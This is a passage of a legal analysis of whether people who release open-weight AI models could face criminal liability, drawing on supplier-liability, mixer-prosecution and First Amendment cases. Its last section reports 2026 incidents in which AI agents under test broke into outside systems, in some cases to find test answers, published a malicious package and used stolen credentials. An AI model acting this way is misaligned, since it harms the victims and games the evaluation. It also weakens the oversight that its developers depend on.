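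Kagan's own opinion came in a suit by the Mexican government against seven American gun manufacturers. A federal statute blocks most suits over the criminal misuse of guns, but allows them where the manufacturer knowingly broke a gun law and so caused the harm. Mexico argued that the manufacturers had aided and abetted dealers who sold illegally to traffickers. The Court therefore had to apply the criminal law of aiding and abetting in a civil case. Under that law, a helper must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about", another of Hand's phrases.

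All nine justices sided with the manufacturers. Kagan had "little doubt" that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But the manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to the dealers. Mexico did not name the dealers who supplied traffickers or give reason to think the manufacturers knew who they were. Failing to police the dealers was an omission, which rarely counts as participation in a crime unless the law imposes a separate duty to act. Mexico also pointed to pistols with names such as "El Jefe", which cartel members liked, but Kagan answered that many law-abiding Hispanic Americans might like them too.

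She left some room for liability when the help isn't tied to a specific crime but is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". She also doubted that selling to known rogue dealers on the same terms as to everyone else could ever be aiding and abetting without something more.

The most recent decision, the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), is also the most favorable to suppliers. Cox provides internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for music copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices of illegal music sharing on particular connections. In that period, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

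The Supreme Court reversed, holding that Cox was liable only if it intended its customers to infringe. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement, as some file-sharing companies did when they marketed their software for it, or that the provider tailored its service to infringement, leaving it with no "substantial" or "commercially significant" lawful use.

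Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She objected that it would protect a provider even if a new customer told it that his last provider had cut him off for piracy, and it sold him a connection anyway. In her view, near-certain knowledge can sometimes prove intent. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person, can be liable for the shooting even without wanting it. Cox did not know enough to establish intent this way, because each notice identified a connection and not the person using it.

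### What prosecutors say about *Cox*

The Court decided *Cox* two weeks before the hearing on Storm's acquittal motion, and Storm's lawyers relied on it. Prosecutors replied that a civil copyright case does not govern a criminal conspiracy charge.

The Copyright Act does not mention liability for helping an infringer, and the majority in *Cox* was "loath to expand" a rule that judges had made. Congress wrote conspiracy and aiding and abetting into the criminal code, so a judge in a criminal case has no similar reason for caution.

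But the reply doesn't work against the gun manufacturers' case, where the Court applied the criminal statute directly. It would also be strange to imprison someone for help that was too innocent to justify damages. The Justice Department itself argued for Cox in the Supreme Court. And Storm's prosecutors used the copyright test's wording when they said there was no evidence that Tornado Cash was capable of "substantial or commercially significant" noncriminal uses.

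The supplier cases should help Storm less on count two, on which he was convicted, than on the laundering and sanctions counts. If Storm ran a business that transmitted money he knew was criminal, he violated Section 1960 himself, and the government does not have to show that he wanted the thieves to succeed.

They would help a releaser most, because a prosecutor would usually have to connect the releaser to another person's crime, and the Court has repeatedly said that knowledge alone is not enough to make that connection.

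### A hacking tool and an unanswered email

Taylor Huddleston's case is a closer comparison for AI developers than cases involving sugar or guns. Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, a program that lets one computer control another. Technicians use remote-access software to repair colleagues' machines, but hackers also used NanoCore to steal passwords and watch people through their webcams. Huddleston sold it for $25 on Hack Forums, a site popular with hackers.

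Huddleston pleaded guilty in 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, although prosecutors did not accuse him of hacking anyone. He said he had written NanoCore for legitimate users, and he had disabled the copies of some buyers he caught misusing it. A judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison in 2018.

Because Huddleston pleaded guilty, the case set no binding precedent, but it shows what prosecutors looked for. The program had lawful uses, so they needed evidence of his intent, and much of it came from where he chose to sell the program. His efforts to cut off abusers could support either side, because they suggest that he disliked some of the hacking but also that he knew about it and kept selling in the same place.

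Roman Sterlingov's case raises the narrower question of how a jury can decide what an operator knew. An undercover federal agent sent Bitcoin Fog an incriminating message and then put bitcoin through the mixer. Nobody answered the message, but the mixer returned the agent's bitcoin within two days. L33tz and Baydakova report in *Sterlingov Appeal* that prosecutors told the appeals court in May 2026 that jurors could infer Sterlingov had read the message, since he spent much of his time online and devoted much of his attention to Bitcoin Fog.

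Sterlingov's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, objected mainly to venue. He said that if an unanswered message is enough to establish venue, an agent with a keyboard could bring any website in the world into an American court. One judge replied that Sterlingov had, in a way, answered, because the agent got the bitcoin back.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction in September 2026. Law360 reports that the court accepted venue and found the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to the Bitcoin Fog mixer sufficiently reliable. That evidence was a major point of dispute because Sterlingov says he was only a user of the mixer. Neither finding means that an unanswered message alone proves knowledge.

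The inference is reasonable for one person running a small service full-time, but much weaker for a company with thousands of unread messages or a volunteer who uploaded a model and stopped checking the account. In those cases, prosecutors would need records showing that somebody opened the warning, or evidence that people at the company took steps to avoid seeing it.

### How far deliberate ignorance stretches knowledge

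That second kind of evidence would support an instruction on deliberate ignorance, the doctrine that let Sterlingov's jury treat avoidance as knowledge. The Supreme Court stated the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law. The defendant must both believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

If a mixer operator strongly suspects that a customer is a drug dealer and sets up a filter to delete that customer's messages unread, a jury could treat the operator as knowing what the messages would have revealed. An operator who leaves messages unread in the inbox may be careless, or even reckless, but has not taken a step to avoid learning the truth.

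The doctrine can satisfy the knowledge requirement, but prosecutors must still prove intent. In the Second Circuit, jurors may use it to find that a defendant knew a conspiracy's illegal aims, but not to find that the defendant meant to join. The result also depends on which fact the defendant avoided. The van renter from the earlier example may be sure that one of a thousand customers is a burglar, but declining to investigate them all does not amount to knowing which one.

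A company that releases open-weight models generally can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so failing to watch them is not deliberate ignorance. Cancelling a planned test because the lawyers don't want the result on file would look much worse. If the test was meant to measure whether the model can break into servers, a jury might treat the company as knowing that the model can. Prosecutors would still have to show what the company knew about somebody's plan to use that ability.

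### When Storm should have walked away

At the April 2026 hearing, Judge Failla focused less on whether Storm knew about criminals than on which of his acts were crimes. The fullest account is L33tz's *Acquittal For Storm?*, written for an outlet that sympathizes with Storm.

Defense lawyer Brian Klein began by noting that the government agrees running a mixer can be lawful. He said there was no evidence that the founders had designed theirs for criminals. According to Klein, the government was faulting Storm for things he had failed to do, such as building a registry of users, and "that's just really a negligence case".

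The judge did not accept that description. She said prosecutors were relying on Storm's "affirmative conduct" and that she probably would not listen if Klein wanted to talk about negligence. But she later added that she might still find the conduct insufficient. She also said the founders' private messages showed they were worried about criminal liability, but that whether those worries were justified might be a separate issue.

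Judge Failla then asked prosecutor Ben Arad, "At what point, factually, did criminal liability inhere?" Arad answered that "every step he took that was in furtherance of that service" was criminal. He said Storm could have avoided committing a crime by shutting Tornado Cash down or by withdrawing from running it. Failla said she was "concerned" if the theory was merely that Storm kept a business running while knowing that people used it for bad purposes.

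Arad explained that criminal money is harder to trace when a pool also contains a lot of clean money, so an improvement that attracts honest users helps launderers too. The judge compared this with Microsoft updating Windows, where honest users and criminals alike may enjoy choosing their background colors. She did not accept that a website improvement of that sort, equally useful to both, could count against Storm.

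Arad is right about the mechanics, but the argument also covers innocent users. If anything that enlarges the pool furthers laundering, then Ann furthers it when she deposits her own savings. She is innocent only because she does not intend to help a thief, so the government must still prove what Storm intended. In The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*, Patrick Wilson of the Solana Policy Institute, a crypto policy group, called the theory "alarming" and warned that lawful activity could become illegitimate once enough criminals use a tool.

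A D.C. Circuit judge made much the same argument as Arad a month later, in Sterlingov's appeal. The judge said every payment into Bitcoin Fog advanced the conspiracy by enlarging the pool, but this reasoning relied on the jury's verdict that Bitcoin Fog was for money laundering. Storm's jury could not agree on the laundering charge, so his prosecutors cannot treat the criminal purpose as established and every later improvement as advancing it.

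Klein, for the defense, took up the judge's question about timing from Storm's side and asked when the right time to walk away would have been. "Nobody knows," he said. He put the illicit share at no more than 15 percent over the whole period charged, far below the roughly half that the government's tracing expert had suggested for large hacks and scams. He asked how large the share would have to be before continuing showed criminal intent.

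That is a good objection to any theory based on percentages, because a developer can't know the illicit share of a pool on a given day, and investigators still disagree about it years later. It is weaker against a theory based on a particular event. In April 2022, the FBI publicly blamed the Lazarus Group for the enormous Ronin theft. Prosecutors could have dated Storm's liability from that announcement and listed what he did afterwards to keep the website running.

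Even on that narrower theory, Storm can say that he treated the thieves like everyone else, as Cox treated its subscribers. Prosecutors can reply that Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, while Storm misled victims and added screening he expected to fail. Arad told the judge that Storm had lied to BitMart's lawyer by saying he couldn't recover the stolen funds because he did not control the pools. According to Arad, Storm controlled "the Tornado Cash protocol as a whole". But what Storm said about the pools was true, which complicates the accusation. If jurors thought he was trying to mislead a victim, they could treat the email as evidence of a guilty mind, though sending a misleading email is not itself money laundering.

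Klein also pointed out that Tornado Cash and its website are still running. If Storm had left, the thieves would not have been stopped, but his own part in the service would have ended. This matters for people who release model weights, because someone who publishes them and does nothing more ends their involvement at publication.

### What a releaser knows and what a releaser does

Every large AI company knows that some people will use its models for fraud or hacking. This general awareness is very unlikely to be enough to make a releaser liable for aiding and abetting or conspiracy. The gun manufacturers had the same kind of knowledge about their dealers. Weights may also pass through several strangers' hands, so a releaser is often further from the harm than a gun manufacturer two steps up the supply chain. If a rogue AI agent did the damage, there may be no criminal whom the releaser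 could have helped.

A releaser can receive a specific warning of misuse without having done anything more to assist it. Suppose a security firm reports that a ransomware gang is using a particular open-weight model in its attacks. The releaser can't recall the gang's copy. If the releaser leaves the download page up, the gang gets nothing new and is treated like every other visitor, which is close to how the social media companies treated ISIS. The warning would matter more if the gang then asked for a special license or help with its setup and the releaser agreed. Under Sotomayor's approach, a warning that identifies the person and the planned crime could help prove intent, but only in combination with help the releaser gave afterwards.

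The government's theory in Storm's case would hurt releasers most when they update a model after being warned of misuse. If every step that furthers the service is a crime, a company that learns of the ransomware gang could not safely publish a faster version of the model. Judge Failla's Windows example suggests a better test, whether the update gives the wrongdoers something beyond what it gives everyone. Making the model faster would usually pass that test, but removing a safeguard because people on a hacking forum complained about it might not.

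The argument about clean money does not apply to AI, because honest people who download a model do not help the gang use its own copy. The "every step" theory would also give a releaser a reason to stop publishing safety fixes after a warning, because even a fix keeps the project going and prosecutors might say it was only for show. To avoid that result, a court would have to look at what each update did.

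Marketing to wrongdoers is the clearest route to liability. Huddleston sold his program where hackers shopped, and one of Samourai's founders recommended its mixer to a person who asked how to clean dirty bitcoin. A releaser who advertises a model on a criminal forum as good for writing ransomware has encouraged crime in much the same way, even if the same file has thousands of lawful users. Calling a model "uncensored" is much weaker evidence of encouragement, because novelists and security researchers also want models that refuse less, just as law-abiding buyers may want a pistol that appeals to cartels.

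Helping a user privately can be as legally damaging to a developer as advertising to the public. Coin Center's Peter Van Valkenburgh warned in 2026 that a Senate draft of the CLARITY Act would not protect a developer who answers an email by helping the sender launder funds. The same caution applies to an engineer who answers technical questions about an open-weight model. Explaining how to run the model on a cheaper machine is ordinary support, unless the person asking has said the machine will be used to attack a hospital.

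## Whether publishing code or model weights is protected speech

A person charged over an open-weight release could also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers publishing the weights. US courts have accepted for more than 25 years that computer code can be speech, but this has rarely stopped them from enforcing laws aimed at what the code does. Whether the First Amendment protects model weights is unsettled.

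### How courts test a limit on speech

A prior restraint stops speech before it reaches anyone, for example by requiring a government license to publish. Courts almost always strike down such restraints, but they apply other tests when someone is prosecuted after publication under an ordinary criminal law.

Strict scrutiny applies when a law restricts speech because of what it communicates. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny applies when a law targets conduct and burdens expression only incidentally. The law must then serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden speech much more than necessary. The Supreme Court used this less demanding test in 1968 to uphold the conviction of a man who burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War.

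Speech integral to criminal conduct gets no protection. A robber who demands cash in a note, for example, can still be punished for the robbery. In the leading case, *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice* (1949), the Supreme Court let Missouri stop a union from picketing to force an ice company into an illegal agreement.

### Encryption and DVDs

In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon that needed an export license. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission for both. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the license requirement was an unlawful prior restraint on Snuffle's source code, the version that programmers write and read. The court reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express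 ideas, as mathematicians use equations. It left open whether the same was true of object code, the version that a computer runs.

The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein*, often cited for the slogan "code is speech", has no legal force. Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing.

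*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding precedent in the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a professor, wanted to post encryption source code online to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It also said that the government could justify regulating the code by what it does, and sent the case back for a lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny.

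A year later, the Second Circuit showed how little protection that might provide. Eric Corley had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, and film studios sued under a federal law against distributing such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the court agreed that both the source code and the object code were speech, since a programmer could learn from either. But it upheld an order against posting them because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock a disc, regardless of the ideas the program expressed. The court also said that instructions addressed only to a computer are never protected.

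*Corley* is the most important of these cases for the mixer developers, because it binds trial judges in Manhattan.

### Storm's free speech defense

Storm argued that the charges punished him for writing and publishing software. Judge Failla rejected this argument in September 2024, in the same ruling in which she held that Section 1960 does not require control. She followed *Corley* in treating what code does when it runs as something other than speech. She added that even if the charges burdened expression, the statutes would survive intermediate scrutiny, which would be the right test because they apply regardless of any message.

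The trial made the speech argument harder for Storm because much of the evidence concerned the service he ran around the code. Even if the First Amendment protects publishing code, that protection does not extend to handling stolen money.

Since the verdict, Storm's lawyers have relied more on the chilling effect, the risk that developers will stop publishing lawful software for fear of prosecution. Lewellen's unpublished crowdfunding program is some evidence that this happens. But when courts worry about chilling speech, they often require proof of a more culpable state of mind rather than grant immunity. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a person can be convicted of making threats only if they were at least reckless about how others would take their statements. Storm's jury had to find more than recklessness to convict on count two.

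The defense has a more specific argument against the sanctions charge, because the sanctions statute bars the president from restricting the export of "information or informational materials" in any format. Its examples include publications, films and CD-ROMs. Two federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. If Tornado Cash's code is informational material, Storm can argue that making it available to North Koreans was lawful. Prosecutors can respond that count three concerns keeping a service running for a sanctioned group, not exporting a program to it. The exemption doesn't affect count two, but it could matter at the retrial.

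This argument would fit someone who releases model weights better than it fits Storm. A person who posts finished weights for anyone to download has exported a file and may not have provided a service. A company that lets a sanctioned group use a hosted model would have trouble making the same claim.

### Publishers and agents

Coin Center wants courts to abandon *Corley*'s distinction between what code expresses and what it does. In *Software is Speech*, Van Valkenburgh and Pieper (2026) argue that the Supreme Court has never protected speech less for being useful. Recipes and blueprints also exist so that people can act on them. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down limits on selling data about which drugs doctors prescribe, though the data was dry and drug companies wanted it only for marketing.

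Their own test is whether a developer acts for users or only publishes something that users run themselves. They compare a person who puts an immutable smart contract on a blockchain to a composer whose score is played by an orchestra, because that person has published instructions that the network's computers carry out when a user asks. A developer who holds customers' money, or keeps a key that can redirect it, does more than publish and may need a license. The same is true of someone whose website sends every transaction through a server where the operator can block it. They also accept that the government can punish a publisher who defrauds users.

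Tornado Cash's website would be a close case under this test. Users approved their own transactions, but the founders paid for the website's connection to the blockchain and could screen visitors.

The test comes from *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), which concerned whether the author of an investment newsletter had to register as an adviser. Van Valkenburgh and Pieper quote a passage from Justice White's separate opinion that distinguishes publishers from professionals who take a client's affairs "personally in hand". The majority ruled for the newsletter on statutory grounds and did not decide the constitutional question, so *Lowe* is weaker authority than the paper suggests.

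A bigger problem with Coin Center's test is that it was designed to decide who needs a license, not who helped commit a crime. Someone who rents a van to a burglar is not the burglar's agent, but can still be guilty of aiding the burglary. Prosecutors dropped the claim that Storm should have registered, so a court that adopted the test would still have to decide whether he could be punished for knowingly moving stolen money.

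### Files for printing guns

The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, took nearly the opposite view two months before the Coin Center paper. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on 3D printers. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, and the company sued. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal article, describes the years of procedural disputes that followed.

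On 12 February 2026, the court held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Anyone claiming protection must first show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Judges should consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it communicates. The court gave viruses and ransomware as examples of code whose distribution a state can restrict without automatically violating the Constitution.

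Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its gun files contained or how people used them, and the company had turned down a chance to add those details. The court did not decide that gun files are unprotected speech.

Van Valkenburgh and Pieper object that the court put the questions in the wrong order. They think a judge should accept that publishing information is speech and then ask whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. The Third Circuit had already answered their use of *Sorrell*, noting that the Supreme Court had called the case for treating the data as speech "a strong argument" but had not decided the point. The court read *Sorrell* fairly, but the objection about order is still a good one. Under *Junger*, the government has to justify restricting source code that communicates ideas, whereas in New Jersey the code's author must first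 prove that it counts as speech.

Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to resolve that disagreement. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court requested a response in September and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Court's docket for *No. 26-184* (2026). By early December, the Court had not said whether it would take the case. A ruling for the company could help people who release model weights, but the petition asks about "communicative computer code", and it is debatable whether weights communicate anything.

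### Whether weights are speech

Several groups raised the First Amendment in 2024, when the Commerce Department asked for comments on open-weight models. A joint comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and Mozilla warned that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". In its own comment, CDT (2024) said the government might have to tailor its policies to satisfy the First Amendment. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

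The scientific argument is that researchers publish weights, often with a paper, so that others can check and build on the work. A description of a model is a poor substitute for its weights, as a summary of an experiment is for its data.

Another argument starts from what language models produce. An essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that laws on creating and sharing large language models regulate "pure speech" and should face strict scrutiny. It does not make this claim about models built to play Go or predict how proteins fold.

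Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks there is no general right to distribute weights. A programmer can read source code and understand the idea, but even a skilled engineer who opens a file of weights sees only billions of numbers. People use the file mainly to run the model. Rozenshtein accepts that a seismograph's raw output is just as unreadable and may still deserve protection as scientific data, but replies that people mostly use weights to do something, not to describe the world.

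He also borrows an example from Orin Kerr, another law professor. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make selling padlocks speech. If anything that teaches people about itself were speech, the First Amendment would cover everything.

The padlock example rebuts the claim that weights are speech simply because people can learn from them. It is less convincing when a researcher releases a small model so that colleagues can examine how it represents grammar. The colleagues cannot read the weights unaided, but they can study them with software, as astronomers do with telescope data. Under the Third Circuit's test, that researcher would have a reasonable claim to protection, and a stronger one than a company that releases a model mainly so that businesses can build products on it, even though the two files might look alike.

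Even if weights are not speech themselves, restricting them might violate the rights of people who use a model to write or to find information. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls it "wacky" to question "whether words strung together are speech", and the same reasoning would make it hard to ban the weights that produce those words. Rozenshtein similarly argues that the government could not ban video games just because nobody reads their object code. But he points out that most people use AI models through a company's servers and do not need the weights. This point is weaker for people who need to run a model privately, or whose work the hosted models refuse to help with.

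Scholars also disagree about whether a model's outputs are protected speech. The law professor Peter Salib warns that protecting them could have "dire" consequences for lawmakers trying to write safety rules.

The breadth of a law would also matter. Nobel and colleagues note that earlier governments considered banning only narrow categories of code, such as strong encryption and DVD-decryption tools, while some AI proposals would in practice rule out the open release of certain frontier models. If a court treated weights as speech, such a broad ban would be harder to defend than a rule about one dangerous ability. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, another Lawfare essay, calls the First Amendment case against California's vetoed safety bill "quite weak", though its writers disagree about whether the bill was good policy.

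### The murder manual

A court could accept that model weights are speech and still rule against the person who released them. In 1983, Paladin Press published *Hit Man*, a book of instructions for contract killers. Ten years later, James Perry followed many of the instructions when he murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Horn's former husband had hired him.

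The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* explains that the First Amendment applies to such lawsuits because a court exercises government power when it orders a publisher to pay damages. *Hit Man* was clearly speech because it was a printed book.

The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Fourth Circuit revived it in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). The court held that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher who gives detailed instructions for murder and intends readers to use them. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its request to end the case early, that it meant to help criminals and had helped Perry. Few defendants would concede as much, but the court said that even without the concession, a jury could have inferred the intent from the book's contents and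 marketing. Paladin settled in 1999 and agreed to stop selling the book.

If a publisher can be liable for a book, a person who releases weights intending to help a ransomware gang is unlikely to avoid liability by calling the weights speech. *Rice* was a civil case and does not bind courts outside the Fourth Circuit, but the rule that the First Amendment does not protect speech integral to a crime supports the same conclusion in a prosecution.

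The Fourth Circuit also said that the First Amendment may prevent liability where a publisher merely foresaw or knew that somebody could misuse the information. A general-purpose model is much more like a chemistry textbook than like *Hit Man*, since a poisoner might use the textbook but most readers buy it for other reasons.

Courts have treated careless publishers more leniently than they treated Paladin. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guidebook to pick wild mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable. But it contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which it called "highly technical tools" and compared to a compass. A prosecutor would argue that model weights are more like the charts than the book.

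That comparison could matter after a rogue AI incident. The releaser probably did not want anyone to commit a crime, so *Rice* would be of little use to the government. A prosecutor might then have to argue that the releaser was reckless, and a court that regarded the weights as speech would have more reason to require proof of intent.

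## Which crimes could be charged after a rogue AI incident

Since July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have each disclosed that their models broke into other organizations' computers, although nobody at the companies had chosen those targets. These break-ins are the closest real examples of rogue AI agents, and lawyers disagree about whether anyone committed a crime.

### The intrusions of 2026

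The most serious known case involved Hugging Face, a public site where many releasers post their weights. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into its servers to look for the answers. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials, but saw no evidence that they had tampered with its public models. OpenAI (2026) said its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review report, adds that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers. OpenAI did not disclose those two incidents until outside researchers found them.

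Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the worst effect as access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials taken from it to get further into the company's network. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. *Media Monitor* put Anthropic's total at four incidents by late September.

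Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had behaved similarly. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, in one case by guessing passwords (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Google said the companies suffered no damage (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026).

All of these incidents arose in tests of the models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, notes that none of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases came from customer use, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler says the same of the early disclosures. The company that built each model had also arranged the test and could examine the records afterwards.

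No public report appears to link a comparable intrusion to downloaded model weights, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. The victims in the Anthropic case learned of the break-ins because Anthropic read its own logs, and a person running a downloaded model at home may not keep logs or may not want to share them.

The legal response so far has been civil. Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI. Fifteen state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI keep its records and stop the testing until it could show the testing was safe. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the announcement from the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, says OpenAI "released" the model, but the company was testing it internally and had not published its weights.

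California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of stonewalling state investigations and endangering computer systems (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and seeks an injunction and $2,500 for each violation (EconoTimes, 2026, *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches*). State AI laws were of little use because they require companies to report only much more serious events, such as those causing more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

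The FBI had not publicly announced any investigation by late September, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). There is no public sign that prosecutors have charged anyone since.

### Who accessed the computer

The obvious federal charge is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US statute against hacking. Its most relevant provisions, all in 18 U.S.C. § 1030, are these:

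| Provision | What the defendant must do | What must result |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | The defendant obtains information |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly send a program, code or command | The defendant intentionally causes damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | The defendant recklessly causes damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization | Damage and loss, even without recklessness |

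Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think (a)(5)(B) could fit the OpenAI case. In *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), they argue that a company consciously disregards a known risk if it turns off a model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the internet.

That may well be reckless, but under (a)(5)(B) recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* makes this objection: "There's no such thing as negligently hacking someone." The provision fits an intruder who breaks in to read somebody's email and recklessly crashes the server.

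Cohen and colleagues also rely on the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a self-copying program in 1988 that disabled computers across the early internet. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction in 1991 although he had not wanted to disable any computers. But Morris intended the unauthorized access, since he wrote the program to enter machines he had no permission to use, while somebody who publishes a general-purpose model has no such plan.

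Their other example is a civil suit against Porsche over a software update that did unintended damage. A judge let a CFAA claim go forward because Porsche had deliberately entered the cars' systems. The ruling could matter to a releaser whose update server changes other people's agents, but only if the releaser enters machines without their owners' permission. Sending weights to someone who asked for them is not an intrusion.

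In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered who accesses a website when an AI agent visits it. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser lets an agent shop for its user, and had won an order blocking the agent. The appeals court rejected the order. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that the court treated a person, not the agent, as the one who accesses a computer, which leaves open who that person is. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) suggests the answer may depend on whether the user's device or the AI company's system contacts the website.

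Under that approach, a person who only publishes weights has a good defense, because the machine that contacts the victim belongs to whoever downloaded the weights or rents computing power to run them. A company that hosts the model has a weaker one. The ruling came early in a civil case and does not bind judges in Manhattan.

Proving damage could also be difficult. The statute defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, and an agent that copies a file may leave the original unchanged. If Google's model did no damage, as Google says, a charge under any part of (a)(5) would fail, but one under (a)(2), which covers obtaining information, could still succeed. It is less clear whether Anthropic's booby-trapped package did damage, because it ran hidden code on other people's machines.

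### Ohm, Kajunju and Bailey

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, gave the Senate an argument for treating the OpenAI intrusion as a crime. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any long report on the incident would make it read like an indictment containing "the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

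Under *New York Central*, a 1909 Supreme Court decision, a company is liable for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If an employee had hacked Hugging Face to raise a test score, OpenAI might have been guilty even if no manager knew. It would be odd if a company could avoid that liability by giving the same work to software.

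But Ohm's substitution of a model for an employee also assumes that the model has the missing element, intent. Courts hold a company responsible for its employee's intent, and no American court has yet held that an AI model has intent in the legal sense. The blog post on Hugging Face rejects attributing intent to a model because doing so comes close to granting it personhood. Just Security's guide expects companies to face more liability of this kind as they hand decisions to agents. Its closest example is a Canadian tribunal's decision that Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares, but that was a civil negligence claim and did not depend on the chatbot's intent.

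Even if a court fully accepted Ohm's comparison, it would expose a releaser to little liability, because an agent running on a stranger's computer to do the stranger's work would count as the stranger's employee, not the releaser's.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that the first company whose AI agents hacked someone could say it had not known they might. After several incidents, Kajunju says, no company can claim that, so another break-in would be "at a minimum knowing".

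OpenAI's history best supports this argument. On 27 June, about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. Staff on call decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A jury could find that decision careless or even reckless. But according to the blog post, nobody at OpenAI knew Hugging Face was involved until the attack was over.

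Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorized. Knowing that agents sometimes break into computers does not meet that requirement. In 1986, Congress also raised the mental state the CFAA requires for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally", to avoid punishing people who enter a system by mistake. Kajunju's argument is much stronger in a negligence suit. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that more frequent incidents could make it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable.

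Leonard Bailey, who used to run the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, says he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute. He also doubts that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology neutral. A neutral law against unintended access would also cover a faulty backup program that connected to the wrong server.

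Other former officials are also divided. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly. Kiran Raj, a former senior department official, thought it "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies had meant to do this.

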